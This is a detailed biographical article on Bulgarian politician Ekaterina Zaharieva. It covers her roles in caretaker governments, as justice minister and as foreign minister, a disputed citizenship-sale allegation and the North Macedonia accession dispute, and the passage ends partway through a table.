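# Ekaterina Zaharieva: career from Bulgarian minister to EU Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation

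## Legal training, public administration and two caretaker governments, 2001–2014

Ekaterina Zaharieva (born 8 August 1975 in Pazardzhik) is a Bulgarian lawyer and politician who has been European Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation since 1 December 2024. Each member of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, is responsible for a policy area. According to her official Commission profile, *Ekaterina Zaharieva*, hers includes the EU's Horizon Europe research funding programme, support for young technology companies and the use of artificial intelligence by European scientists. She belongs to GERB, Bulgaria's main centre-right party, which is led by Boyko Borisov and is a member of the European People's Party.

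She has held the posts below. The years come from the European Parliament's CV for her 2024 hearing, *Ekaterina Zaharieva*, and the more exact dates come from official and press records.

| Dates | Post | Government or superior |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | Lawyer | – |
| 2003–2007 | Legal adviser, Ministry of Environment and Water | – |
| 2007–2009 | Director of legal, regulatory and administrative services, same ministry | – |
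| 2009–2011 | Deputy minister of regional development and public works | Minister Rosen Plevneliev, first Borisov government |
| January 2012 – March 2013 | Secretary-general to the president | President Plevneliev |
| 13 March – 29 May 2013 | Deputy prime minister; minister of regional development and public works | Raykov caretaker government |
| 2013–2014 | Head of cabinet to the president | President Plevneliev |
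| 6 August – 7 November 2014 | Deputy prime minister for economic policy; minister of regional development; minister of investment planning | Bliznashki caretaker government |
| Until 2015 | President's office | President Plevneliev |
| 18 December 2015 – 27 January 2017 | Minister of justice | Borisov |
| 4 May 2017 – 12 May 2021 | Deputy prime minister for judicial reform; minister of foreign affairs | Borisov |
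| April 2021 – September 2024 | Member of the National Assembly, Bulgaria's single-chamber parliament | – |
| Up to 2023, between parliaments | Project manager, ANZAK Invest (five assignments of two months) | – |
| Since 1 December 2024 | European Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen |

Her CV lists her as a member of parliament from 2017. But under the Bulgarian constitution, deputies give up their seats while they serve as ministers, so she did not begin sustained work in parliament until 2021.

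### From the law to a deputy minister's post

Zaharieva attended a German-language high school in Pazardzhik and took a master's degree in law at Plovdiv University. Her CV lists further training at ENA, the French school of administration in Paris, at the Institute of Public Administration in Dublin, and with the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. After two years as a lawyer, she joined the Ministry of Environment and Water in 2003.

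She was a legal adviser there from 2003 and director of legal and regulatory services from 2007, according to The Sofia Globe's *Meet Bulgaria’s Raikov caretaker cabinet*, a set of ministers' CVs from March 2013. Novinite's *Bulgaria's Caretaker Ministers* (2014) also gives 2007 as the year she took over the directorate. The Commission's profile merges the two jobs and lists her as a director for the whole period from 2003 to 2009. The CV for the hearing gives both titles, "Legal counsel and Director", against a single span of years, which supports two successive jobs but does not date the promotion.

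Zaharieva was an adviser, not a head of department, in the run-up to Bulgaria's accession to the EU on 1 January 2007. A candidate country has to write EU environmental law into its own, so a lawyer in the environment ministry would very likely have worked on such texts. A different directorate handled the negotiations. Nona Karadzhova ran the ministry's European integration department from 1997 to 2005 and took part in the accession talks on the environment, according to Novinite's *Nona Karadzhova*. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Zaharieva says she worked "relentlessly towards the accession", but she names no law or negotiation. She was probably one of many officials who helped prepare for Bulgaria's entry.

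Zaharieva entered politics through Rosen Plevneliev, who became minister of regional development in Borisov's first government in 2009. He brought her from the environment ministry into his political cabinet, the small group of appointees around a Bulgarian minister, and she became one of his deputies that summer. Deputy ministers hold political posts, and under the constitution the prime minister appoints and dismisses them. The ministry looked after roads and public works and managed the Operational Programme Regional Development, the plan under which Bulgaria spent part of its EU regional money for 2007–2013. Zaharieva has since described her job there as steering regional and cohesion policy. Cohesion is the EU's term for spending meant to narrow the gap between richer and poorer regions.

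Plevneliev left the ministry in 2011 to run for president, and won. The Bulgarian Presidency's *President Rosen Plevneliev signed his first decrees*, from January 2012, lists Zaharieva's appointment as chief secretary, the post her CV calls secretary-general. Tsvetlin Yovchev was Plevneliev's first head of cabinet, or chief of staff. Zaharieva took that job in 2013, after her first period as a caretaker minister.

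The secretary-general's work was largely management. The Bulgarian Presidency's *Administration* (2012) lists the post first, followed by five committees (on matters such as pardons, asylum and citizenship), ten policy and press secretaries, and the legal, protocol and finance departments. A head of cabinet usually works closer to the president's own agenda. Neither job gave her a ministry's budget or powers, since a Bulgarian president does not run the government unless parliament cannot form one.

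### How a caretaker government is formed

A caretaker government is a temporary cabinet that the president appoints to run Bulgaria until an election. Article 99 of the constitution, in the 1991 text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, sets out the steps that applied in both 2013 and 2014:

1. The president consults the parliamentary groups and asks the candidate of the largest party to form a government.
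2. If that candidate fails within seven days, the task passes to the candidate of the second-largest group.
3. If that attempt fails too, the president turns to a candidate from one of the smaller groups.
4. If there is still no agreement, the president appoints a caretaker government, dissolves the National Assembly and calls an election within two months.

Most presidential decrees also need the signature of the prime minister or a minister, but Article 102 exempts the decree appointing a caretaker government. Plevneliev could therefore choose ministers without a parliamentary vote or anyone's consent, and they answered to him.

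President Rosen Plevneliev drew on people he knew for the caretaker governments. Zaharieva had worked for him since 2009, first in the ministry she was about to take over and then in the presidency. Another aide, Deyana Kostadinova, his secretary for social policy, became a deputy prime minister in 2013, and two more presidential secretaries, Rumyana Kolarova and Martin Ivanov, became ministers in 2014.

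A caretaker cabinet has narrow powers. Georgi Bliznashki, the caretaker prime minister of 2014, said it could not amend the constitution, pass laws or plan the budget (Bulgarian Presidency, *President Rosen Plevneliev Presented the Structure, Membership and Priorities of the Caretaker*, 2014). It can spend within the existing budget, issue orders, negotiate with Brussels and draft bills for the next parliament to accept or reject. Its term is short and uncertain. In both 2013 and 2014 the election fell exactly 60 days after the cabinet took office, and the cabinet then stayed until the parties agreed on a successor, which took 17 days in 2013 and 33 in 2014.

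Zaharieva's route into government is harder to take today. A 2023 amendment to the *Constitution of the Republic of Bulgaria* (Constitutional Court of Bulgaria) requires the president to choose the caretaker prime minister from among the speaker of parliament and the heads and deputy heads of the central bank, the audit office and the ombudsman's office. The president now appoints the other ministers on that person's proposal. Neither of the prime ministers she served under in 2013 and 2014, an ambassador and a law professor, would have been eligible.

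### The Raykov government, 13 March to 29 May 2013

Protests over utility bills, monopolies and poverty brought down Borisov's first government, and parliament approved its resignation on 21 February 2013, as Novinite reported. No party formed a new government, and on 12 March President Plevneliev announced a caretaker cabinet under Marin Raykov, Bulgaria's ambassador in Paris, and an election on 12 May. In the Bulgarian Presidency's *On 13 March President Rosen Plevneliev will appoint a caretaker cabinet* (2013), he said he had disregarded party affiliations and that the ministers had proved they had none. However, both Zaharieva and Raykov had been deputy ministers in the GERB government that had just fallen, Raykov at the foreign ministry.

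Her familiarity with the ministry helped in a term of 77 days. When her GERB predecessor, Lilyana Pavlova, handed over a report on the ministry's work since July 2009, Zaharieva said that only the past year's details would be new to her. According to the Ministry of Regional Development and Public Works' *Minister Ekaterina Zaharieva* (2013), her priorities were mostly to keep existing work going: daily monitoring of large transport projects, steady use of EU regional funds, talks on the next funding programme, energy efficiency in buildings, and printing the voter lists for the May election.

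Raykov's cabinet had to work within a budget that parliament had already approved, so most of its flexibility came from EU money, which Bulgaria had been slow to use. Two days before the change of government, the outgoing EU funds minister, Tomislav Donchev, said in Novinite's interview *Outgoing Bulgarian EU Funds Minister* that the country had used only 37% of about €8 billion. He thought 65% was realistic by the end of 2013. Agence Europe's *Bulgaria makes progress* (2013) reports that Johannes Hahn, the EU commissioner for regional policy, told Zaharieva in Brussels on 27 March that he was pleased with Bulgaria's faster spending. She had been minister for two weeks, so most of the credit belonged to her predecessors, though she had been one of the ministry's deputies until 2011.

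That spring the government raised the grant for making blocks of flats more energy-efficient, a programme under her ministry, to 75% of the cost. Plevneliev counted the increase among the cabinet's achievements in the Bulgarian Presidency's *President Rosen Plevneliev* (2013). The money came through a project that ran in 36 cities from 2012 to December 2015, described in the Ministry of Regional Development and Public Works' *Energy Renovation of Bulgarian Homes*. Getting neighbours to apply and builders to finish takes years, and even with the larger grant the project ended with only 156 buildings fully renovated and another 138 approved but not done, according to the same ministry's *Lilyana Pavlova*.

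The cabinet also compiled electronic files on the big infrastructure projects so that the public could follow the spending. Plevneliev said it had sped up work on the Trakia motorway and the second Danube bridge too, but both projects were already long under way and were due to be completed in June, after the caretakers had left. Plevneliev, who had appointed the cabinet, concluded that it "did not make serious mistakes". At the outset, Assen Vassilev, the caretaker economy minister, had called it unrealistic to expect a 60-day government to solve the energy sector's problems, Novinite reported.

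On 29 May the new National Assembly elected Plamen Oresharski prime minister by 120 votes to 97. Zaharieva handed the ministry to Desislava Terzieva the same day and said she hoped work on infrastructure and energy efficiency would continue (Ministry of Regional Development and Public Works, *Desislava Terzieva*, 2013). She then returned to the presidency as head of cabinet.

### The Bliznashki government, 6 August to 7 November 2014

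Oresharski's government resigned on 23 July 2014, after little more than a year in office. It had faced more than 400 days of street protests, and the ruling coalition had done poorly in the European elections. The parties in parliament declined to form another government, so Plevneliev appointed Bliznashki, a professor of constitutional law, to lead a caretaker government and called an election for 5 October. Zaharieva returned with a wider brief than in 2013, as deputy prime minister for economic policy and head of two ministries, regional development and investment planning. Plevneliev introduced her as "a committed expert" with long organisational experience.

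She inherited a worse position this time. The European Commission had suspended payments under two programmes, Environment and Regional Development, and contractors and town halls were waiting for payment in the middle of the building season. The 2014 budget assumed two billion leva (about €1 billion) more revenue than in 2013. The state could not collect that extra revenue, and the outgoing parliament had refused to revise the budget. There had also been floods, and the country's fourth-largest bank was in serious trouble.

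Zaharieva's main decision was to pay the builders from the national budget and claim the money back later, rather than wait for Brussels to lift its suspension of payments. After meeting the national associations of municipalities and builders, she announced that requests for 188 million leva had already come in, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *"Breath of fresh air" for Bulgarian municipalities and builders*. The money would come mainly from a 500-million-leva national investment programme for the regions. A caretaker cabinet could move money within the budget but not add to it, and Plevneliev had already promised to review each of the previous government's regional projects and redirect the savings.

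The reasoning was that delay would cost more than the advance. Zaharieva estimated that Bulgaria stood to lose over three billion leva by the end of the year. Ginka Chavdarova, head of the municipalities' association, said that a council that missed its deadlines would have to repay the whole grant to the Commission. More than 120 municipalities, with over 80% of the population, had projects under the Environment programme alone. She welcomed the decision, although her members still did not know why Brussels had imposed the sanctions. Svetoslav Glossov of the builders' chamber was satisfied "at this stage" with about half of what companies had asked for. Their approval counts for more than the president's because they had been waiting for months, but they were also about to be paid. The advance did not address whatever had led the Commission to stop the payments.

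Paying the builders left the ministry short of money for other work. In a television interview, reported in Novinite's *Deputy PM Zaharieva*, she said that the ministry had spent 78% of its annual budget in the first six months of 2014, before she arrived. She said it lacked 10 to 11 million leva for winter road maintenance, a gap she expected to reach 40 to 50 million by spring, and needed another 80 million for roads damaged by the floods. Work on motorway viaducts and 34 worn sections of the Trakia motorway had stopped. She blamed unrealistic revenue forecasts and defended the cabinet's proposed budget revision as the minimum the state needed to keep functioning. These were her own figures, given in an argument with the previous government. The caretaker cabinet could draft the revision, but only the newly elected parliament could pass it.

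The same limit applied to energy policy, which she oversaw as deputy prime minister for the economy. On 6 November, the day before she left office, she told reporters that the cabinet had carried out most of its economic tasks. *Deputy PM Zaharieva Reports Back on Caretaker Cabinet's Performance in Economy Sector*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, gives examples including a new Energy Board and draft amendments to the Energy Act. A caretaker government could set up the board in 93 days, but a parliament still had to adopt the amendments, which the cabinet had approved at its last meeting.

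Borisov returned to power on 7 November, leading a coalition of GERB and the Reformist Bloc, a centre-right alliance. His minister of regional development was Lilyana Pavlova, who had handed Zaharieva the same ministry 20 months earlier. Zaharieva returned to the president's office and stayed there until Borisov appointed her to his cabinet at the end of 2015.

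## Minister of Justice, 2015–2017, and the citizenship-for-money allegation

Zaharieva became minister of justice on 18 December 2015, nine days after her predecessor, Hristo Ivanov, resigned in a judicial reform dispute over the membership of the council that governs judges and prosecutors. Parliament had settled that question by the time she took office. Her job during her 13 months in Borisov's second government was to turn the amended constitution into ordinary law.

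### Why Ivanov resigned

The Supreme Judicial Council appoints, promotes and disciplines Bulgaria's judges and prosecutors and manages the judiciary's budget. Parliament elects some of its members and the magistrates elect others. Until 2015 they all sat as one body, so judges and prosecutors voted on each other's careers. Ivanov, who had come into government from an organisation campaigning for court reform, proposed splitting the council into a college for judges and a college for prosecutors. Parliament accepted the split, but between the two readings of the constitutional amendments, MPs took one of the parliament-elected seats from the prosecutors' college and gave it to the judges' college.

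In the version passed at first reading, parliament would have chosen six members of the prosecutors' college, matching the five elected by prosecutors and investigators plus the prosecutor-general. Ivanov had wanted that balance, according to DW's *Bulgaria's justice minister resigns* (2015). Cutting parliament's share to five gave the prosecutors a majority, and critics expected the elected ones to follow the prosecutor-general for the sake of their careers. In the judges' college, parliament's share rose from five to six, so more political appointees would decide on judges. Ivanov told MPs on 9 December that one could increasingly speak of "the rule of the prosecutor-general" in Bulgaria, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria Justice Minister resigns over judicial reform amendments*. His three deputies resigned with him.

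Two days later, judges from several Sofia courts, including the president of the Supreme Court of Cassation, protested outside the Palace of Justice, according to Rechters voor Rechters (2015), a Dutch judges' group. Parliament passed the amendments anyway on 16 December, by 189 votes to 39 with one abstention (EUbusiness' *Bulgaria adopts controversial legal reforms*).

Borisov nominated Zaharieva the same day. She was still President Plevneliev's head of cabinet, and was a lawyer but had never held a government post in justice. Ivanov's resignation had split the Reformist Bloc, GERB's coalition partner. Most of it stayed in the government, but Radan Kanev led his party, Democrats for a Strong Bulgaria, into opposition. Borisov said all the groups behind the cabinet supported Zaharieva, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian PM names President’s chief of staff Zaharieva as new Justice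 Minister*.

### The reform she took over

The European Commission had monitored Bulgaria's courts and its handling of corruption since the country joined the EU in 2007, through a series of regular reports with recommendations called the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The European Commission (2016) published one on 27 January, less than six weeks after Zaharieva took office. It called the constitutional amendments an important step, despite the late change to the seats. It also listed problems that remained: few final convictions for high-level corruption, a slow response to alleged wrongdoing by senior judges at the Sofia City Court, and more than 45 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights had found that Bulgaria failed to investigate effectively.

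Zaharieva inherited a large set of draft amendments to the Judicial System Act, the law that governs courts and prosecutors. Ivanov's ministry had drafted them and put them out for consultation in spring 2015, then waited for the constitutional debate to finish. The Commission wanted Bulgaria to pass the amendments in 2016, fix the criminal procedures that delayed complex cases, and commission an independent analysis of the prosecution service. It also wanted a new anti-corruption law, since parliament had rejected the government's first draft in September 2015.

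The government split its changes to the Judicial System Act into two parts. The first, in March, put the new council into law, and the second, in the summer, dealt with the work of courts and prosecutors.

### The first package: the council

The cabinet approved the first bill on 2 March 2016, according to Bulgarian National Television's report *Bulgaria’s cabinet approved draft amendments to Judiciary System Act*. Two weeks later parliament backed it on first reading by 118 votes to 19. The bill barred prosecutors on the council from decisions about judges' careers and discipline, and judges from decisions about prosecutors. Each college would vote openly, by qualified majority and with no option to abstain. Parliament would need two-thirds of its members to elect its share of the council, and magistrates would elect theirs directly by secret ballot.

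Zaharieva argued that the voting rules were the safeguard against political control. She said that the members chosen by parliament could not take personnel decisions alone, and that the Council of Europe's Venice Commission had insisted on the qualified majority. The two-thirds rule made it harder for a governing coalition to fill the seats by itself, but it could not restore the balance Ivanov had wanted in the prosecutors' college, because the constitution now fixed the number of seats.

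In the debate, critics focused on turnout. Mihail Mikov, the Socialist leader, said that with the relaxed quorum 30 people could choose council members for some 2,300 judges. Atanas Atanassov of the Reformist Bloc found it absurd that parliament needed two-thirds while magistrates could vote without a quorum, and refused to support the bill. Zaharieva answered that they had misread it. She said more than half of all eligible magistrates had to take part for the election to be valid, and the lower quorum applied only to choosing committees and hearing candidates. However, Danail Kirilov of GERB, who also defended the bill, said that a quarter of the judges would be enough, according to BTA's *Parliament Approves Amendments to Judicial System Act on First Reading*.

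### The second package: courts and prosecutors

The second bill, which was more ambitious, moved power inside each court from its president to the general assembly of its judges. The assembly would decide how many divisions the court had, who sat in them and which types of case each one heard. It would also hear the candidates for president. The court president would mostly manage the building and the staff. A president who controls those decisions can reward or punish a judge without giving orders about any case, and the government described self-government by judges as a way to curb such influence.

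For prosecutors, the bill banned oral orders on how to handle a case, which leave no record of who gave them, and set a three-month limit on preliminary checks. The amendments also let the council's inspectorate examine magistrates' integrity and conflicts of interest from January 2017. Judges, prosecutors and investigators had to declare their property and interests to the inspectorate. They also had to declare their memberships, including those in secret or informal societies, for a public register, according to the Bulgarian National Assembly.

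Zaharieva called the bill the most sweeping reform of the judiciary's basic law in 25 years. Parliament passed it on first reading on 29 June by 116 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, and adopted it on 26 July (BNT's *Bulgaria’s Parliament adopted changes to the Judicial System Act concerning judicial self-governance*).

Kanev made the most precise criticism, saying that the bill was strong on self-government for judges but weak on "the deficiencies of the prosecution service", as quoted in BTA's *Parliament Passes Judicial System Act Amendments on First Reading*. The Movement for Rights and Freedoms, by contrast, objected to making the heads of courts depend on their subordinates. Zaharieva replied in general terms that the government had to write a text for the public and not for "one judicial authority or another", which did not answer Kanev's point. A ban on oral orders makes pressure from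 above easier to trace, but the prosecution remained a hierarchy under a prosecutor-general who faced few checks.

In 2016 the government asked for outside help with the prosecution service. Experts from Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom analysed it and made recommendations through a Commission programme that advises member states on reform. By January 2017 Bulgaria had not yet drawn up a plan to carry them out.

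Two other reforms were unfinished. Zaharieva's ministry had prepared amendments to the Criminal Procedure Code to shorten criminal proceedings and make corruption easier to prosecute. The Commission thought they would bring a substantial improvement, but parliament had not yet adopted them. The parties in parliament again failed to agree on the anti-corruption bill, which would have created a single agency to check senior officials' property and conflicts of interest. The cabinet had proposed that bill, so its failure reflects less on Zaharieva than the fate of her own bills does.

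### The Commission's verdict and the end of her term

In December 2016 Zaharieva told Bulgarian journalists in Brussels that the country hoped for a decision to end the monitoring before the Commission's mandate ran out in 2019, according to Jeliazkov's *January EC Report on Bulgaria to Assess 10 Years' Progress*. The European Commission's next assessment, *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism*, came out on 25 January 2017, two days before she left office. It reviewed the decade since Bulgaria joined the EU against six benchmarks and closed none of them.

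| Benchmark | Progress since 2007 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judicial independence | Substantial | Practical results from the new constitutional rules |
| 2. Legal framework | Some | Simpler criminal procedures; better law for corruption and organised crime cases |
| 3. Continued judicial reform | Some | Reform of the prosecution; fairer workloads and disciplinary proceedings |
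| 4 and 5. High-level corruption; corruption at local level and at the borders | Limited | An anti-corruption law and agency; final convictions |
| 6. Organised crime | Substantial | A record of final convictions |

These grades cover several governments, so the Commission's comments on 2016 are a better measure of Zaharieva's 13 months as minister. The Commission found "additional significant progress" on the judicial reform strategy and praised the consultation behind the two packages, though the anti-corruption strategy was still at an early stage. Zaharieva had carried out the main legislative request made to her a year earlier. Ivanov had done much of the drafting, but she got the legislation through a parliament that had just altered his constitutional reform. Whether the new rules would change anything depended on the council to be elected in 2017.

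Borisov resigned in November 2016 after GERB's candidate lost the presidential election. Her term ended with his government's on 27 January 2017, when a caretaker minister, Maria Pavlova, took over the ministry. Zaharieva returned to government that May as foreign minister and deputy prime minister for judicial reform.

### Citizenship by descent

Zaharieva's time at the justice ministry later led to an allegation of corruption. It concerns how foreigners of Bulgarian origin become citizens, a process that then involved three institutions. The State Agency for Bulgarians Abroad certified that an applicant had Bulgarian ancestry, the Ministry of Justice examined the file and proposed citizenship, and the presidency granted it. Paskalev's *Facilitated naturalisation of ethnic Bulgarians seems very lucrative business* identifies the certificate as the weak point, because the agency could issue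 it without any set standard of proof. Citizenship was free to anyone who qualified, but a Bulgarian passport gives the right to live and work across the EU, so a false certificate was worth a good deal of money.

Katya Mateva, a lawyer who had joined the justice ministry in 2005, became its director of citizenship in 2012. She told EU Reporter, in *Whistleblower reveals corruption in the sale of passports goes to the top*, that she had found thousands of applicants registered at about ten addresses, one of them a plot containing only an electrical transformer station. The ministry sent three warnings about the agency in 2013 and 2014, two to prosecutors and one to a government inspectorate. Prosecutors confirmed the irregularities in February 2014. In 2016, while Zaharieva was minister, Mateva held up about 7,000 files that lacked proof of ancestry.

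The ministry dismissed Mateva in 2017, officially because her administrative failings had delayed procedures, according to DW's *Brisk trade in golden visas, EU citizenship* (2018). Mateva said that the delays came from the files she had blocked. Zaharieva was minister for only the first 27 days of that year. In the interview, Mateva linked her dismissal to another politician, Krasimir Karakachanov, a nationalist who was deputy prime minister by 2018, and said that he boasted of having fired her.

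### The accusation and the denial

In 2018 Mateva accused Zaharieva of taking part, as justice minister, in a scheme to grant citizenship for money. Zaharieva denied it at the time and faced no consequences, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Corruption allegations cast shadow over Ekaterina Zaharieva's candidacy for European Commissioner* (2024), published when the allegation resurfaced during her candidacy. The article does not quote her denial or mention any investigation of her, so the lack of consequences does not show that a court or prosecutor examined the accusation and cleared her.

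Several organisations repeated the accusation in 2018 without adding evidence. *Bulgarian authorities investigate fraudulent sales of citizenship*, from GLOBALCIT, an academic observatory of citizenship law, said that a deputy prime minister, a minister and an MEP had been named as participants, and referred readers to the news site Euractiv. The radio's account also comes from Euractiv, via Politico. The S&D Group's *EU must act against alleged illegal passport selling in Bulgaria* named Zaharieva, Karakachanov and the GERB MEP Andrey Kovatchev and called for an EU inquiry. The group, the centre-left rival of GERB's group in the European Parliament, asked for action only "if the allegations are proved".

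None of these accounts cites a document, a payment or a second witness against Zaharieva. Mateva was more specific about Karakachanov, alleging that he had received between €550 and €1,500 for each Macedonian given a passport. Her long interview with EU Reporter does not mention Zaharieva. Mateva and Petko Petkov, a former deputy justice minister, both told DW more generally that senior politicians had not been keen to stop the sales. Mateva's account of the false certificates is well supported, since prosecutors had confirmed irregularities years before the scandal became public.

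### The arrests at the agency

The criminal case that made the scandal international concerned other people. On 29 October 2018 prosecutors raided the State Agency for Bulgarians Abroad and detained about 20 people. The journalist Ahchieva reports in *Passports-for-bribes in Bulgaria* that they charged four, including the agency's head, Petar Haralampiev. Prosecutors suspected him of taking bribes and leading an organised crime group that sold false certificates of origin. His lawyer said he denied the charges.

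Buyers from countries including North Macedonia, Moldova and Ukraine had allegedly paid up to $9,000 for a certificate. According to OCCRP's *Bulgarian Officials Charged in Passport Scam* (2018), the authorities said they had evidence that the fraud began in 2017, a month after Haralampiev took charge of the agency. If so, almost all of the alleged crime took place after Zaharieva had left the justice ministry. The agency was also outside her ministry; in 2018 it answered to another deputy prime minister, Valeri Simeonov. But Mateva and DW trace the trade in certificates back to at least 2012, so the case covers only part of what Mateva described.

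The case has not produced a verdict. By October 2026, Haralampiev's trial had gone on for six years with almost no progress, according to Mediapool's *Делото за продажба на българско гражданство „боледува“ вече шеста година* (2026).

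## Foreign minister, 2017–2021, and member of parliament until 2024

Zaharieva was foreign minister from 4 May 2017, when Borisov formed his third government, until 12 May 2021, her longest term in any ministry. GERB held 95 of the 240 seats in parliament, so it governed with the 27 deputies of the United Patriots, a nationalist alliance, according to Freedom House, a US organisation that rates democracies. Nationalist parties formally joined a Bulgarian government for the first time since the end of communism. Krasimir Karakachanov, one of the alliance's leaders, became defence minister. His party had long campaigned on Macedonia, which became the hardest subject of Zaharieva's term.

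Zaharieva was also deputy prime minister for judicial reform. This seems to have been a coordinating role, because the Ministry of Justice, which drafts the bills, had its own minister, at first Tsetska Tsacheva. In 2017 a new Supreme Judicial Council took office under the election rules Zaharieva had taken through parliament the year before, and the European Commission welcomed the procedure. Parliament also passed the long-delayed anti-corruption law, overriding a veto by President Rumen Radev, Plevneliev's successor, who thought the law would not work. It is unclear how much of this was her doing. Freedom House left its rating of Bulgaria's judiciary unchanged for the year. In October 2019 the Commission concluded that Bulgaria had made enough progress to end the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, as Zaharieva had hoped when she was justice minister. It formally closed the mechanism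 in 2023.

### The Council presidency, January to June 2018

Bulgaria held the Council presidency for the first time in the first half of 2018. The role, which rotates among EU countries every six months, involves chairing most meetings of the member states' ministers. Bulgaria had less time to prepare than planned because Britain gave up its turn after voting to leave the EU, which brought Bulgaria's forward by six months, and early elections in 2017 took up further time. Lilyana Pavlova, the former regional development minister, ran the preparations as minister for the presidency.

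Zaharieva chaired the General Affairs Council, in which foreign or European affairs ministers prepare EU summits and deal with enlargement. The chair steers the agenda and looks for compromises, but any member state can block a decision on enlargement. While she was chair, the council also discussed the EU's next long-term budget and held a hearing on the rule of law in Poland, under a procedure that can lead to a member state losing its voting rights.

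The government gradually narrowed a long list of priorities to one, the Western Balkans (Serbia, Montenegro, Macedonia, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo). All six wanted to join the EU, but Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, had said at the start of his term in 2014 that enlargement was not a priority. In May 2018 Sofia hosted the first summit in 15 years between EU leaders and leaders from the region. It produced commitments on transport and energy links, security, young people and digital services.

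The General Affairs Council on 26 June was the harder test. The day before, Zaharieva told journalists that Bulgaria would propose inviting Macedonia and Albania to begin accession negotiations, and that four out of five member states agreed, according to Jeliazkov's *Bulgarian EU Presidency to Propose Launch of Accession Negotiations with Macedonia, Albania*. Germany was among the supporters. France and the Netherlands were the main sceptics, and the Dutch parliament had voted against opening talks with Albania days earlier, Agence Europe's *Complicated discussions likely at General Affairs Council* reported.

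Zaharieva did not get the invitation, but the ministers agreed to a path towards opening negotiations in June 2019, if the two countries kept up their reforms. The Council of the EU's *Enlargement and Stabilisation and Association Process* (2018) required Macedonia to show further results in its courts and corruption cases, its intelligence services, and its public administration. National parliaments and EU leaders would still have to approve the start of talks.

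It was the first time since 2015 that the ministers had agreed on any conclusions about enlargement. In the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2018), Zaharieva called the agreement "a major achievement". Two days later she said that opening a clear path for the two countries had been the presidency's "most ambitious goal", according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She also said the countries now had clear time limits, but the ministers missed the June 2019 date, France blocked the talks that October, and the EU did not agree to open them until March 2020.

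Bulgarian experts interviewed for KInsights' *When not failing is a great success* (2018) agreed that the presidency's greatest success was avoiding any major failure. Vessela Tcherneva of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said that nobody in Europe had really wanted to talk about the Western Balkans until Bulgaria and the Commission made them a topic. Vladimir Shopov, a foreign affairs adviser, thought the high-level meetings had produced few tangible commitments. Lyubomir Kyuchukov, a former ambassador, pointed out that the declaration from the Sofia summit mentioned neither enlargement nor membership, and called it a step back from what the EU had promised the region in 2003.

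President Radev was harsher, saying in his office's *The President* that the government had concentrated on the Balkans while Europe argued about migration and the future of the EU, and had used the EU Council presidency for publicity at home. He dismissed the 78 legislative files the government had closed as "mere statistics". Radev had won office with Socialist backing and was in open conflict with Borisov, but he was right that migration had overtaken the Balkans on the EU's agenda. Bulgaria's attempt at a compromise on asylum rules had failed, mainly because Italy and Hungary opposed it.

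*Expert Evaluation of the Bulgarian Presidency of the Council*, by Veleva-Eftimova and Haralampiev, gives a more detached assessment, based on 17 interviews with officials and advisers in Brussels. Most were satisfied with their Bulgarian colleagues but rated them average compared with those from other presidencies. The interviewees had worked on particular laws, so their answers reflect the work of Bulgaria's civil servants more than Zaharieva's chairing. Her own result was the June compromise, which kept enlargement possible but did not settle when it would happen.

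### The friendship treaty with Macedonia

Bulgaria had recognised Macedonia as a state in 1992, but it did not accept that the Macedonian people and language had always been separate from Bulgaria's. The usual view in Sofia is that Macedonians were Bulgarians until 1944, when Yugoslavia's communists began to build a new nation. Most Macedonians see this view as a denial of their identity.

Borisov and Zoran Zaev, Macedonia's new prime minister, signed a friendship treaty in Skopje on 1 August 2017, three months after Zaharieva took office. The treaty was based on a joint declaration from 1999, and several governments had worked on it, according to The Sofia Globe's *Prime ministers Borissov and Zaev sign Bulgaria*. It set up a joint commission of experts on history and education and provided for joint commemorations of shared historical figures. It also kept the 1999 formula on language,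 under which each country calls its official language by the name in its own constitution.

Zaharieva's role was to bring the treaty into force. Parliament ratified it on 18 January 2018 by 186 votes to none, according to the National Assembly of Bulgaria's *Parliament unanimously ratifies Treaty for Friendship, Good Neighbourly Relations and Cooperation* (2018). In February she and her Macedonian counterpart, Nikola Dimitrov, exchanged the ratification documents. According to the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Treaty for Friendship between the Republic of Bulgaria and the Republic* (2018), she said that trade had already grown by 11% and tourism by 10% since the signing. That period is too short to show that the treaty caused the growth.

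Radev welcomed the treaty but thought the government had rushed it. In June 2018 Macedonia reached a separate agreement with Greece, which had blocked its path to the EU for years over the country's name. The agreement renamed the country North Macedonia and dealt directly with identity, history and language. Radev said Bulgaria had instead left those questions to a commission of historians with no political power. By November 2019 the commission had met nine times without agreeing on the most disputed figures, above all Goce Delchev, a revolutionary killed in 1903 whom both countries regard as a national hero. The Macedonian side then suspended its participation, citing elections at home.

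### From support to a block, 2019–2020

In June 2019 Zaharieva still supported opening negotiations without delay. When EU ministers postponed their decision, she said the EU had "to respond adequately" to the two countries' reforms, according to Nezavisen's *Bulgaria ‘regrets’ EU ministers’ delay on decision on accession talks*. Her government also backed a joint appeal for talks to start.

Bulgaria's position hardened that autumn. In September Radev gave the government a month to guarantee that the commission would resolve every dispute. Otherwise, he said, the government should draft a new position that made Bulgaria's demands mandatory conditions of membership. On 9 October the cabinet adopted a "framework position" with more than 20 demands, and parliament endorsed it the next day by 129 votes to 4, with one abstention. Zaharieva presented the document as conditional support for North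 Macedonia. She also said that separating North Macedonia from Albania "would be a mistake that could lead to instability in the region", as quoted in BTA's *Foreign Minister Zaharieva*.

In March 2020, Bulgaria let the EU's decision to open talks pass but attached a statement of its conditions, published in the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2020). Bulgaria said the conditions followed from the 2017 treaty. In *EU*, a study from a policy institute in Skopje, Ristevska Jordanova and Kacarska (2020) compared the statement with the treaty and found that many of the conditions went further than the treaty did.

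| Bulgaria's demand, March 2020 | What the treaty contains, according to Ristevska Jordanova and Kacarska |
|---|---|
| Agree on the main figures and events of the two countries' "common history" up to 1944 | A joint commission on history, but no mention of 1944 |
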